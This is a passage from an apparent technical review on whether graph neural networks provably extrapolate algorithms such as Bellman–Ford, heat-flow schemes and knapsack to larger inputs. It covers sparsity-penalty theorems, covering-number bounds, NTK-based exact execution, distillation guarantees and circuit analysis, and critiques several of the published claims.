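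$$rq\,a + (rb + c)$$

This is a straight line in a, and it equals a for two different values of a, so its slope rq is 1 and its intercept rb + c is 0. In the two-edge paths, a reaches the far node as its neighbour's value instead of as an edge weight, and the same argument gives rp = 1.

Two kinds of wrong solution still satisfy these equations. If p, q and r are all −1, the message from the unreached node is always the smallest, so the output is the same for all four one-edge paths. If p = q = r = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, the model is right for distances of at least 1 but outputs 1 for anything shorter. The source, where the correct value is 0, reveals this error. (The printed proof instead uses a path with an edge of weight 0, which is not among the eight.)

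Theorem 2.2 of the preprint extends the argument to small errors. If the model is off by less than ε/20 at every node of the eight paths, for some ε between 0 and 1, then on any graph

$$(1-\epsilon)\,d(v) - \epsilon \;\le\; h_v \;\le\; (1+\epsilon)\,d(v) + \epsilon$$

where d(v) is the correct value after one step of Bellman–Ford. For example, an error below 0.005 on the eight paths guarantees that the model turns a distance of 1,000 into something between 899.9 and 1,100.1. When Nerem and colleagues trained the toy model by gradient descent, its parameters approached the predicted values.

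### A price on every non-zero parameter

A realistic network has far more parameters than five, and it can fit a few tiny graphs in countless ways that have nothing to do with shortest paths. Nerem and colleagues exclude these with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{v} \big|h_v^{(L)} - d_K(v)\big| \;+\; \eta\,\|\theta\|_0$$

The sum runs over the M nodes in the training graphs that the source can reach, and d_K(v) is the correct value after K steps. ‖θ‖₀ is the number of nonzero parameters, and η is the penalty for each one. A network that minimizes this loss is the sparsest one that fits the data.

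The training set must contain the following graphs:

- A single edge of weight 1, with the starting values 0 and β.
- A path with edges of weight 1 and 0, on which the algorithm has already taken one step, so the values are 0, 1 and β.
- Paths of K + 1 edges, also one step into the algorithm. The first edge has a whole-number weight a from 0 to 2K, one later edge has a weight b of either 0 or 2K + 1, and all other edges have weight 0.
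- A graph H_K with two rows of K + 1 nodes. Edges along a row have weight 0, and diagonal edges from one row to the other have weight 1.

For K = 2 this comes to 18 graphs with 71 nodes in total.

Theorem 2.3 assumes that L ≥ K and that

$$0 < \epsilon < \eta < \frac{1}{2M(mL+mK+K)}$$

If the network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, then for every node v of every graph whose total edge weight is below β,

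$$(1-M\epsilon)\,d_K(v) \;\le\; h_v^{(L)} \;\le\; (1+M\epsilon)\,d_K(v)$$

### Why ten parameters are enough

The proof first counts how many non-zero parameters Bellman–Ford needs. Take m = L = K = 2, so that the network has two layers, each module has two weight matrices, and the task is two steps of the algorithm. In each layer, the first matrix of the message module needs two non-zero weights, one for the neighbour's value and one for the edge. Its second matrix needs one weight to pass on their sum, and the two matrices of the update module need one each. That makes five per layer and ten in total. In general the number is

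$$mL + mK + K$$

The update modules account for mL, because every layer has to pass its values on, including any layers beyond the K that carry out the algorithm. The message modules of those K layers account for mK, and the extra weight for the edge accounts for the remaining K.

### Why fewer are not enough

The second step of the proof shows that every sparser network fails on one of two training graphs. In the graph with a single edge, only the starting values distinguish the two nodes. If an update module had a weight matrix of all zeros, its output would be the same for both nodes, and no later layer could restore the difference. The network would give both nodes the same value, although the correct values are 0 and 1. Every matrix of every update module therefore needs at least one non-zero weight.

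H_K tests the message modules. In H₂, the upper row is v₀, v₁, v₂ and the lower row is u₀, u₁, u₂. The source is v₀. The correct values are as follows.

| After step | v₀ | v₁ | v₂ | u₀ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | β | β | β | β | β |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | β | β | 1 | β |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network has to give different answers at v₂ and u₂. Both nodes have the same neighbours, v₁ and u₁, and each has one edge of weight 0 and one of weight 1. They differ only in that the edge of weight 0 connects v₂ to v₁ but u₂ to u₁. A layer therefore cannot distinguish them if its messages ignore either the edge weights or the neighbours' values. The same is true of v₁ and u₁ one column earlier, so the difference between the rows can advance by only one column per layer. The network therefore needs K layers whose messages use both inputs.

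The penalty η for each non-zero parameter is small enough that a network cannot lower its loss by using fewer parameters than it needs. If it gives the same answer for two nodes whose correct values are 0 and 1, their combined error is at least 1, which adds at least 1/M to the loss. With m = L = K = 2, the total penalty for all ten parameters is less than 1/(2M). An eleventh parameter would add η to the loss, but the network is assumed to be within ε < η of the minimum. Any network that close to the minimum must therefore have exactly ten non-zero parameters, in the places that the argument requires.

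### From ten parameters to the algorithm

Third, the proof simplifies the network. With so few parameters, each node passes on only a single number. All the biases are zero, and the remaining weights have to be positive, since a negative one would make the network output 0 at a training node where the correct answer is 1. The K working layers then reduce to

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mu_k \min_{u \in N(v)}\big(h_u^{(k-1)} + \nu_k\, w_{(u,v)}\big)$$

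where the positive numbers μ_k and ν_k are combinations of the original weights. For K = 2, a route that starts at a node with value x and crosses edges of weight w₁ and w₂ gets the length

$$\mu_1\mu_2\,x + \mu_1\mu_2\nu_1\,w_1 + \mu_2\nu_2\,w_2$$

This is Bellman–Ford if all three coefficients are 1, though the individual values of μ and ν need not be. For example, a network with μ₁ = 3, ν₁ = 1, μ₂ = ⅓ and ν₂ = 3 stores three times the distance after its first layer and scales it back in the second.

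The last step uses the long paths to measure the coefficients. The correct value at the far end of such a path is a + b. If only b changes, from 0 to 5, the output should rise by 5, which determines the coefficient of that edge. Changing only a determines the coefficient of x. However, the minimum might pick the wrong neighbour somewhere along the path, and then the output would not depend on a. Nerem and colleagues show that this can happen for at most K of the 2K + 1 values of a. With K = 2, at most two of the five values fail when b is 0 and at most two when b is 5, so at least one value of a works in both cases.

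A loss within ε of the minimum means that the errors at all M training nodes add up to at most Mε. Each coefficient is therefore within Mε of 1, so the network gets the length of every route right to within that fraction, and the length of the shortest one too. (The printed proof ends with 2Mε, because it allows each of two training errors to be as large as Mε. Since the loss limits their sum, the stated bound is correct.)

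### How strong the bound is

The error is proportional to the true distance. With the 71 training nodes for K = 2 and ε = 0.0001, every distance is correct to within 0.71%, whether it is 1 or 1,000. Unlike in the toy model, there is no additional constant error, because the biases are zero. The assumptions also limit Mε to less than 1/20 when m = L = K = 2, so any network that meets them has an error of less than 5%.

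The bound does not depend on the graph's size, because every node applies the same μ_k and ν_k, and a minimum works the same way for any number of neighbours. But the number of steps is fixed. In the preprint's abstract, Nerem and colleagues wrote that the networks "exactly implement" Bellman–Ford and extrapolate to shortest-path problems of any size. In the COLT version, they describe the result more precisely as K steps of the algorithm and K-step distances. With K = 2, the network finds only routes of at most two edges. Finding longer routes requires feeding its outputs back in as inputs, and small errors in the coefficients then compound.

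For a given β, the limit on the total edge weight also restricts the size of the graph. If β is 1,000 and the average edge has weight 1, the graph must have fewer than 1,000 edges. One can use a larger β for a larger graph without retraining the network, because the network's outputs scale with its inputs and the final step of the proof does not depend on the value of β. The outputs scale because a network that meets the theorem's condition has no biases and is therefore homogeneous, like IterGNN.

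### What gradient descent found

Gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of non-zero parameters. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change the count, so the penalty's gradient there is zero. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalized the sum of the absolute values of all parameters (an L1 penalty), which pushes every weight towards zero and in practice often produces sparse networks. They also used squared error instead of absolute error.

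In the main experiment, a network with two layers and 64 hidden units per module learned two steps of Bellman–Ford. Nerem and colleagues added eight more paths to the theorem's training graphs because this made training easier. The test set contained 200 graphs, including cycles of three or four nodes, complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, and dense random graphs. The average relative error was 0.6% with the L1 penalty and 28.8% without it.

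They then tested both networks on sparse random graphs with an average of five neighbours per node. To compute six steps, they ran each network three times in a row. The table gives the relative error as a percentage.

| Steps and training | 100 nodes | 500 nodes | 1,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no penalty | 2.02 | 2.42 | 1.83 |
| Two steps, L1 penalty | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Six steps, no penalty | 6.17 | 8.81 | 9.51 |
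| Six steps, L1 penalty | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

Even without the penalty, the error over two steps was only about 2% and did not grow with the size of the graph. Min aggregation therefore accounts for much of the success on these graphs. The penalty mattered more on the first test set, which has many dense graphs, and when the network ran repeatedly. Over six steps, the penalty reduced the error by a factor of 23 to 30.

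The penalty's benefit depended on the architecture. In the main experiment, the first layer passed eight numbers per node to the second. When Nerem and colleagues allowed only one, the two-step error on the sparse graphs was about 1.8% with the penalty and 3.0% without it. The error with the penalty was about five times that of the penalized network with eight numbers.

With the L1 penalty, the learned weights also approximately converged to an exact sparse solution for two steps of Bellman–Ford. Without it, they did not. In that solution, the first layer multiplies both the neighbour's value and the edge weight by some number s, and the second layer multiplies the neighbour's value by 1/s and the edge weight by 1. Matching weights are stronger evidence than test accuracy alone because they show how the network computes its answers.

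### A certificate for a trained network

Nerem and colleagues prove that a graph network implements Bellman–Ford if its loss is close to the global minimum, but only their experiments show that gradient descent reaches such a loss. *MINAR* (2026), a paper on interpreting such networks, therefore overstates the theorem in saying that a properly designed GNN "will provably learn" Bellman–Ford when trained with sparsity regularization. The experiments also minimized a different loss from the one in the theorem. Wittig and colleagues later replaced the count of parameters with a differentiable penalty.

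The theorem is still useful without a guarantee about training, because its condition can be checked. The lowest possible loss is η(mL + mK + K), which one can calculate before training. Anyone with a trained network can compute its loss on the training graphs, subtract this minimum and obtain a guarantee for all larger graphs, however the weights were found. Gradient descent tends to leave many weights tiny instead of exactly zero, so one may have to set those to zero before computing the loss.

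The ordinary training error provides no such certificate. In an experiment with one layer and one step of Bellman–Ford, the networks with and without the penalty both reached a mean squared training error of 0.002, but their test errors were 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it. Only the number of non-zero parameters distinguished the two networks before testing. A network that misses the threshold may still extrapolate fairly well, as the one without the penalty did on sparse graphs.

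Choosing the training graphs required knowledge of the algorithm. The sparsest network that fits the data implements Bellman–Ford only because no sparser network can fit these graphs. If every edge in the training set had weight 0, all the correct answers would be 0, and the best network would have all its parameters set to zero. Other training graphs can be added to the required ones, but they increase M, so the same ε gives a weaker guarantee.

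All but one of the 18 graphs for K = 2 are paths, which were the worst training graphs for shortest paths in the 2020 experiments. Those experiments trained networks on one answer per graph, with no sparsity penalty. Nerem and colleagues trained theirs on the correct value at every node the source could reach, and many of their paths started with values from partway through the algorithm. Paths can be good training data if the weights, starting values and penalty are right.

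Min aggregation is also part of the design, so the proof does not show that a network would learn to take the minimum by itself. The proof resembles the 2020 hypothesis of linear algorithmic alignment in this respect. That hypothesis states only that some suitable training set exists. Nerem and colleagues specify one for Bellman–Ford, but they do not prove the hypothesis even for this algorithm, because the hypothesis concerns gradient descent on the squared error. Their approach also differs sharply from the earlier theory of infinitely wide networks, in which each weight barely moves from its random starting value, so a network could never become sparse.

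### The same method for heat flow

Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2025), in *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks*, apply the idea to a numerical method from physics. The finite-volume method simulates the spread of heat by dividing a surface into cells and repeatedly updating the temperature T_P of each cell P:

$$T_P \leftarrow T_P + \Delta t\,S_P + \frac{\Delta t}{V_P}\sum_{N} \alpha\,\frac{A_{PN}}{\delta_{PN}}\,(T_N - T_P)$$

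Here Δt is the length of a time step, S_P is a heat source, V_P is the cell's area and α is a material constant. For each neighbouring cell N, A_PN is the length of the shared side and δ_PN is the distance between the two centres. The sum over neighbours matches a GNN with sum aggregation.

Their first theorem concerns a GNN with one layer that learns from graphs of only two cells. If its error on them is below ε at every node, then its error for one time step on any mesh is below

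$$\epsilon\left(4 + \frac{4}{\Delta t} + \mathcal{N}\right)$$

where 𝒩 is the largest number of neighbours a cell can have. With Δt = 0.01 and triangular cells, which have up to three neighbours, the factor is 407, so an error of 0.0001 in training could become about 0.04. This is an absolute error, whereas the bound for Bellman–Ford is proportional to the distance. The learning task is also easier than the formula suggests, because each edge already carries the complete term α(A_PN/δ_PN)(T_N − T_P). The network only has to add its inputs.

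A second theorem extends the claim to deeper networks, with a loss that includes a penalty η for every non-zero parameter, but its condition cannot hold as printed. It requires the total loss to be below some ε smaller than η, and a single non-zero parameter already adds η to the loss. Nerem and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far the loss is above its minimum, which would be the natural correction here too.

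Sparsity again helped in experiments by Garnier and colleagues, who trained networks on 100 two-cell graphs and tested them on meshes of about 300 cells, for single steps and for 50 steps in a row. Networks with and without an L1 penalty fitted the training data almost perfectly, but only those with the penalty had low errors on the larger meshes.

In a harder version, the network received the temperatures, areas and lengths separately, and its modules contained multiplication. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a network's outputs, and report that it recovered the finite-volume formula exactly. This is hard to reconcile with the training set they describe, in which all cells are identical equilateral triangles. If the areas and lengths never varied, a network that had learned a fixed constant in place of A_PN/δ_PN would have fitted the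 training graphs as well as one that had learned the formula.

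## 2026: which algorithms can be learned from small examples, and which cannot

The proofs for Bellman–Ford and heat flow depend on training graphs designed for a single algorithm. In February 2026, Wittig and colleagues published a theorem that applies to many algorithms. (Nerem, who led the work on Bellman–Ford, is one of the paper's three lead authors.) The idea is that if every possible input lies close to some training input, and neither the algorithm's answer nor the network's output changes much between nearby inputs, then a network that is right on the training inputs is nearly right everywhere.

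### Covering all inputs with finitely many examples

The theorem needs a distance d between inputs. A function f is *Lipschitz* with constant B if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le B\, d(x,x')$$

for every pair of inputs, so B limits how fast f can change. The *covering number* for a radius r is the smallest number of points such that every input lies within r of one of them. Ten points cover the numbers from 0 to 10 with a radius of 0.5, but no finite set of points covers the whole number line.

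Let g be the target, f the trained network, and x_i the training input closest to x. Then

$$|f(x)-g(x)| \;\le\; |f(x)-f(x_i)| \;+\; |f(x_i)-g(x_i)| \;+\; |g(x_i)-g(x)|$$

If the training inputs cover the space with radius r, the first term is at most r times the network's Lipschitz constant, and the third is at most r times the target's. The second term is the training error at x_i.

Training therefore has to limit the network's Lipschitz constant as well as its errors. The exact constant is hard to compute, so Wittig and colleagues use an upper bound that they call a certificate. For a simple MLP, one finds the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors together. With N training inputs, the loss is

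$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |f(x_i)-g(x_i)| \;+\; \eta\,\max(0,\; C_f - C_g)$$

where C_f is the network's certificate, C_g is a limit chosen for the target, and η sets the strength of the penalty. To guarantee an error below ε everywhere, for any ε below 1, it is enough to use a smallest possible cover with radius

$$r = \frac{\epsilon}{6(1+C_g)}$$

and to bring the loss below both ε/(3N) and ηr.

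Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 10, C_g is 1, and the error should stay below 0.1. Then r is 1/120, the cover has 600 points, and the average training error must be below 0.000056. It must be this small because the guarantee covers the worst case, and an average error of 0.000056 over 600 points still allows an error of 0.033 at one of them.

The main assumption is that networks with certificates of at most C_g can approximate the target as closely as desired. A certificate can be much larger than the true constant. The identity function has slope 1, but a network that computes it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has a certificate of 2, so C_g would have to be at least 2. If the architecture can represent the algorithm exactly, the designer can use the certificate of the exact solution. Otherwise a useful limit is hard to find for standard MLPs, and Wittig and colleagues point to architectures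 designed to keep the constant low. They also prove a version for targets that need ever larger certificates as the required accuracy increases, which then require a finer cover and more training examples.

### Large graphs as neighbours of small ones

Finitely many graphs can cover graphs of every size because some kinds of aggregation discard much of what distinguishes a large graph from a small one. The minimum of 2, 5 and 5 is the same as the minimum of 2 and a thousand fives. For min and max aggregation, Wittig and colleagues therefore use the *Hausdorff distance*, under which two sets are close if every element of each set is close to some element of the other. If every message in each set is within 0.1 of some message in the other, the two minima differ by at most 0.1, however many messages each set contains.

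An average depends on the proportions of the different messages, but not on their number. The same comparison works over several rounds if it is applied to the trees formed by a node's neighbours, their neighbours, and so on.

A graph with a million nodes is outside the support of a training distribution of small graphs, but the surroundings of each of its nodes can be close to those of a node in some small training graph. The theorem thus reduces size extrapolation to a kind of interpolation, but it cannot do the same for values such as edge weights. If weights could be 10, 20, 30 and so on without limit, no finite set of training graphs would cover them all. The features must therefore stay within a bounded set, and the training graphs must cover all of it, including its boundary.

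The covering set can also be too large to build. Suppose each neighbour sends a number between 0 and 1, and ten levels are enough to cover that range. For one round of min aggregation, there are 1,023 possible sets of levels. For two rounds, a node's surroundings are a set of such sets, and there are 2¹⁰²³ − 1 possibilities, a number with 308 digits. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem doesn't construct the training set and that finding one can take a lot of computation.

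### Algorithms that qualify

GNNs with min, max or average aggregation, or a suitably normalized sum, meet the theorem's basic conditions. A GNN with min aggregation can represent K steps of Bellman–Ford exactly, so a finite training set exists for that task. The large number that stands for infinity doesn't have to grow with the graph here. If no edge weighs more than 5, for example, no route of K edges is longer than 5K, so any number above 5K works.

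A less obvious case is the 0–1 knapsack problem, which asks for the set of items with the highest total value that stays within a weight limit S. It can be turned into a shortest-path problem in which node (i, j) represents having considered the first i items and packed a total weight of j. Skipping the next item means following an edge of length 0 to (i + 1, j). Packing an item of weight s and value v means following an edge of length −v to (i + 1, j + s), which exists only if j + s is at most S. The highest possible value is the length of the shortest route with its sign reversed. For example, if two items have weights 2 and 3 and values 3 and 4, and the limit is 4, only one item fits, so the shortest route packs the second item and has length −4.

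A GNN needs one round per item and one more to compare the final nodes. Since the number of rounds is fixed, the guarantee covers any weight limit but only a fixed number of items. Someone also has to build the graph, which contains S + 1 nodes for every stage. The GNN that failed on subset sum in 2019 had no such graph.

### Targets that grow without limit

The theorem's assumptions exclude every target whose values grow without limit. Finitely many regions cover the whole space, and a Lipschitz function can change only by a bounded amount within each region, so its values are bounded.

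A node's degree is the simplest example. A GNN can compute it by adding 1 for each neighbour, but Wittig and colleagues prove that the degree cannot meet their conditions on graphs of every size. Nodes in complete graphs of different sizes have degrees that differ by at least 1. If the degree is Lipschitz with constant B, such nodes must be at least 1/B apart, so a cover with a smaller radius needs infinitely many points, one for each graph size.

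Yet Xu and colleagues proved in 2020 that an infinitely wide GNN with a max readout learns the maximum degree on graphs of any size from as few as four small graphs. The covering conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Wittig and colleagues describe targets that do not meet them only as "possibly" not learnable.

The same obstacle affects two of the paper's examples. One is the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of edges that connects all the nodes with the smallest total weight. The abstract lists it among the algorithms the framework covers. If every edge has weight 1, the tree's total weight on a graph of n nodes is n − 1. This grows without bound as the graph grows, so it cannot satisfy the theorem on graphs of every size.

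The other is PageRank, which scores web pages by the links they receive. The version in the paper repeats the update

$$r_u \leftarrow (1-\xi) + \frac{\xi}{\deg(u)} \sum_{v \in N(u)} w_{uv}\, r_v$$

where deg(u) is the sum of the weights w_uv and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. All scores start at 1, so the weighted average of the neighbours' scores is 1 as well, and no score ever changes. The usual PageRank formula divides each neighbour's score by that neighbour's own degree. With this correction and ξ = 0.85, a node with 1,000 neighbours that have no other links gets a score of 0.15 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 850.15 after one step, and the score grows with the number of neighbours.

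The paper's argument does work for damped averages in which each node adds its own input instead of the same constant. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, stopping after K rounds leaves an error of at most ξᴷ. With ξ = 0.85, 29 rounds bring the error below 0.01 on a graph of any size.

### Bellman–Ford from K + 1 paths

Wittig and colleagues also prove a more specific theorem for Bellman–Ford, with an explicit training set of only K + 1 paths. Each path has K edges, and the loss uses only the value at its far end. For K = 2, the paths are as follows, where x is a large number.

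| Path | Value at the first node | First edge | Second edge | Correct value at the far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 | 0 | x |
| 2 | 0 | x | 0 | x |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | x | x |

If the weights are positive and the biases are zero, the network multiplies the starting value and each edge weight by a coefficient and adds the results. Each coefficient should be 1, and each path measures one of them.

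The penalty is a weighted sum of the parameters' absolute values rather than a count of the non-zero ones. Gradient descent can reduce this sum directly. Each coefficient is a product of weights from successive layers, and positive numbers whose product is 1 have the smallest sum when they are all 1. Weights in later layers affect more coefficients, so the penalty counts each weight once for every coefficient it affects. The exact Bellman–Ford network, in which every necessary weight is 1, then has the smallest penalty of any network that gets all the coefficients right. With m layers per module, its total loss is η·mK(K + 3).

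If the loss is within ε ≤ ½ of this minimum, then on every graph with non-negative weights

$$\big|h_v^{(K)} - d_K(v)\big| \;\le\; \epsilon\,\big(d_K(v)+1\big)$$

where h is the network's output and d_K(v) is the correct value after K steps. Unlike the covering theorem, this result secures value extrapolation as well as size extrapolation, because it determines the network's coefficients.

The price is a set of extreme constants:

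$$\eta \ge 2K\, e^{mK(K+3)}, \qquad x \ge 4mKN\eta$$

For K = m = 2 and the three training paths, η must be at least 1.9 billion and x at least 93 billion. The minimum loss is then about 39 billion, and the network's loss must be within ½ of it. This condition cannot be checked in the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, where neighbouring numbers of that size are 4,096 apart. According to Wittig and colleagues, either leaving out the biases or including every path twice, with x and with 2x, removes the exponential requirement on η.

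The theorem also allows only one number per node in the aggregation step. With two, the network could take each minimum from a different route. Suppose one number records twice the first edge of a route, the other records twice the second edge, and the network outputs their average. This is correct on any single path. But if one route has edges of 0 and 10 and another has edges of 10 and 0, both minima are 0, and the network outputs 0 instead of 10. Wittig and colleagues conjecture that adding one specially designed graph to the training set would make the restriction unnecessary.

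They trained networks with two or three layers to carry out two or three steps of Bellman–Ford. The table gives test scores on one collection of graphs, averaged over three runs; lower scores are better.

| Penalty | 64 nodes | 256 nodes | 1,024 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted absolute values | 0.0032 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Ordinary L1 | 0.0061 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 |
| L2 (squares) | 0.0336 | 0.0343 | 0.0369 |

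None of the scores changed much as the graphs grew to 16 times the size. The weighted penalty roughly halved the error of the ordinary penalty. The L2 results varied so much between runs that their standard deviations exceeded their averages. The experiments all used η = 0.1, far below what the main theorem requires, so only a variant of the theorem without the exponential requirement could apply. As with the earlier proof, no theorem guarantees that gradient descent reaches a low enough loss.

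### Graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

Some failures do not depend on the training data. If message passing gives two graphs the same output for every choice of weights, no training can make the network give them different outputs.

*Colour refinement*, a procedure published by Weisfeiler and Leman in 1968 and often called 1-WL, shows when this happens. All nodes start with the same colour. In each round, two nodes get different colours if their current colours differ or their neighbours' colours and edge weights do not match. Nodes that always share a colour also share a vector in any GNN that starts with identical features at every node.

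Colour refinement cannot distinguish the following two graphs. Each has a hub joined to six outer nodes by edges of weight 2. In the first graph, edges of weight 1 join the outer nodes into one ring of six. In the second, they join them into two separate triangles. Colour refinement fails because every outer node in either graph has two edges of weight 1 to other outer nodes and one edge of weight 2 to the hub.

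The minimum spanning tree of the first graph consists of five ring edges and one edge to the hub, with a total weight of 7. The second graph's tree consists of two edges from each triangle and two edges to the hub, with a total weight of 8. A GNN must give both graphs the same answer, so it is off by at least 0.5 on one of them. If all weights were 100 times larger, the error would be at least 50.

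Shortest paths cause a similar problem if the source node is not marked. In the ring, the distance from an outer node to the next one is 1, and to the opposite one is 3. But all outer nodes have the same vector, so the network has to give the same answer for both. Marking the source solves this, as its starting value of 0 did in the earlier Bellman–Ford networks. When Wittig and colleagues removed the mark, the test score rose from less than 0.004 to between 0.82 and 0.99.

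For the minimum spanning tree, marking one node may not be enough. Marking the hub changes nothing, because the outer nodes still all look alike. Marking an outer node distinguishes the triangles from the ring after two rounds, because the marked node's two neighbours on edges of weight 1 are also neighbours of each other in the triangles but not in the ring. Wittig and colleagues propose a stronger architecture that marks every node in turn, runs the network each time and combines the results. They prove that this architecture can approximate the cost of the minimum spanning tree, while GNNs without marks cannot. It takes n runs on a graph of n nodes, and the proof covers only what the network can represent.

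### Training on the instructions of an algorithm

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues, January 2026) also guarantees the outcome of training, by idealizing the network and supplying far more of the algorithm. It assumes the NTK regime, in which a formula gives the result of training. The training data are the algorithm's instructions, written in binary, instead of examples of inputs and answers.

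Each node holds a vector of bits, divided into blocks. An instruction pairs one setting of one block with an output. The network learns the instructions one at a time, but when it runs, it has to apply all the matching ones at once, producing a 1 wherever at least one of their outputs has a 1. Ten blocks with two settings each give 20 instructions and 1,024 combinations of settings. The network generalizes by handling combinations that never occurred in training.

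In each round, every node applies the trained network to its bits, then uses a threshold to turn positive outputs into 1 and negative ones into 0. Outputs of 0.3 and 0.7 both become 1, so small errors disappear after every round, whereas in the Bellman–Ford networks they compound. The nodes then send some of their bits to their neighbours, and the GNN adds up the bits they receive.

If two neighbours of a node both sent a 1 in the same slot, they would add up to 2, which is not a bit. To prevent this, each node has a label that no other node within two edges shares, and it writes only to the slot with that label. If no node has more than D neighbours, D² + 1 slots are enough, which is 10 for D = 3.

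Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that such a network can learn to execute any algorithm in which nodes compute and exchange messages in rounds, as long as the degree, memory and message size are limited. Averaging the outputs of more trained networks brings the probability of an error-free execution as close to 1 as desired. This conclusion is stronger than that of the Bellman–Ford theorems, which guarantee only approximate distances, and it does not assume that training happens to reach a low loss.

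The binary format limits the inputs, though. With l-bit numbers, the Bellman–Ford version handles at most 2ˡ − 1 nodes and paths of length at most 2ˡ − 1, or 1,023 for l = 10. Message flooding, which passes a message on until every node has it, does not need a unique number for every node, so it works on graphs of any size as long as the degree stays limited.

Execution is also slow, because each round handles only a few bits and information must travel from node to node. For 100 nodes, 7-bit numbers, a maximum degree of 3 and a largest distance of 10 edges between nodes, the formula for Bellman–Ford gives about 1.8 million rounds, up to a constant factor, while the ordinary algorithm needs at most 99 steps. The number of trained networks to average grows with l²D⁴, so doubling the maximum degree multiplies it by 16. Even with l or D below 10, the calculated number is in the thousands.

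For this reason, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues trained networks only for message flooding. On trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose to 100% as they averaged more networks, and they needed far fewer than the theory requires. They also tested the design on complete graphs with 3 to 15 nodes, using the exact NTK prediction instead of trained networks. Only the full design worked at every size. Versions without the threshold, or with the threshold after the addition, failed or got worse as the graphs grew.

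The designer supplies more here than in any of the earlier approaches. The Bellman–Ford networks had a built-in minimum operation and learned to add, while these networks receive the whole program. The result shows that a trained network can execute a known algorithm exactly, but it doesn't show that the network could discover one from examples.

### Extracting an algorithm from a larger network

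A designer who does not know the algorithm could instead try to extract it from a large network that has already learned the task. Training a small model to reproduce a large one is called *distillation*. In *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (May 2026), Le and Weber study when a large network can be distilled into a GNN whose structure matches the algorithm.

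In their setting, each node holds one bit and updates it for l rounds. The update rule is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about bits and edges in which each answer determines the next question. Each branch of the tree is a chain of conditions, such as "node 1 is connected to node 2, and node 2 holds a 1".

The main assumption concerns the large network's internal activations φ(x). Take any chain of conditions b from the true tree and run all l rounds with b alone as the update rule. The answer must be a weighted sum of the activations,

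$$\langle w, \varphi(x)\rangle = \mathcal{A}^{l}[b](x), \qquad \|w\| \le \tau$$

where 𝒜ˡ[b](x) is the result of this run, w contains the weights of the sum and τ limits their size. The distillation method builds up chains one condition at a time and keeps those for which it finds such a sum. It then uses dynamic programming to join the surviving chains into trees.

Le and Weber prove that, with high probability, the distilled GNN disagrees with the large network on at most a small share of inputs from the same distribution. Like the 2019 guarantee, this one applies only within the training distribution. The theorem doesn't cover larger values, or larger graphs, since the number of nodes is the same in training and testing. It also allows rare errors of any kind.

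The number of examples grows only polynomially, but the running time contains the factor 2^(nrl) for n nodes, trees of depth r and l rounds. With 6 nodes, depth 3 and 6 rounds, this factor is 2¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10³². Le and Weber describe the method as efficient only if the numbers of nodes and rounds are fixed and the trees are shallow.

The match between architecture and algorithm still matters in this setting. A GNN with two rounds can easily determine whether a route of at most two edges connects two given nodes. Le and Weber prove that no ordinary decision tree of polynomial size can do this, so one could not efficiently distil the same computation into a single tree.

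The experiments used graphs of 6 nodes, 6 rounds and a simplified version of the method. The probe error in the table is the average squared error when predicting the results for true chains from the large network's activations, with no limit on w.

| Depth of the trees | Accuracy of the large network | Accuracy of the distilled GNN | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 74–76% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 100% | 90–91% | 0.33 |
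| 4 | 88% | 63–68% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 79% | 66–69% | 0.06 |

This is weak support for the main assumption. The correct results are 0 or 1, so always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25, and the errors at depths 2 and 3 are close to that or above it. The errors at depths 4 and 5 are lower, perhaps partly because long chains of conditions are rarely true, which makes 0 a good guess. With a strict limit on the size of w, as the theorem assumes, the errors were several times larger at every depth. At depth 2, one setting tested every candidate chain, and the distilled GNN still reached only 76% accuracy. A longer search would therefore not help, and the remaining errors must come from the probes or from the way the method joins the chains into trees.

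## What extrapolation shows about the algorithm inside a network

A network can solve problems much larger than any in its training data without having learned a general algorithm, and it can fail on them even if it has learned more than *heuristics*, rules of thumb that work on familiar inputs.

### Success on larger inputs

A network's ability to extrapolate may come partly from its architecture. The designer supplies min aggregation, which works for any number of neighbours even before training, so success on denser graphs is weak evidence about what training added.

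A test may also vary only one property of the input, so a network can pass it with a rule that fails when another property changes. In *MINAR*, for example, a network with two layers and min aggregation learned to compute distances after two steps of Bellman–Ford and, at the same time, to decide by breadth-first search which nodes the source can reach in two steps. It trained on graphs with at most six nodes, yet its reachability decisions were 100% correct on test graphs with up to 200 nodes.

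The researchers then looked for the network's *circuit*, the small set of connections that does the work. They corrupted the inputs, used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributed to the change in the output, and joined the most important connections into complete paths from input to output. The resulting circuit had 11 of the network's 18,432 connections, and nearly all of them belonged to Bellman–Ford. The score for reachability was simply

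$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463$$

where h is an internal value that represents the distance. The score is positive, meaning "reachable", if h is below about 9. Nodes that the source cannot reach keep a value based on the 1,000 that stands for infinity, so they are far above this threshold.

This rule depends on the edge weights, although reachability does not. If all the weights were large enough, h would exceed 9 at reachable nodes too, and the network should misclassify them. The test set varied the size and shape of the graphs, but evidently contained no weights large enough to expose the shortcut.

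### Larger mazes and different mazes

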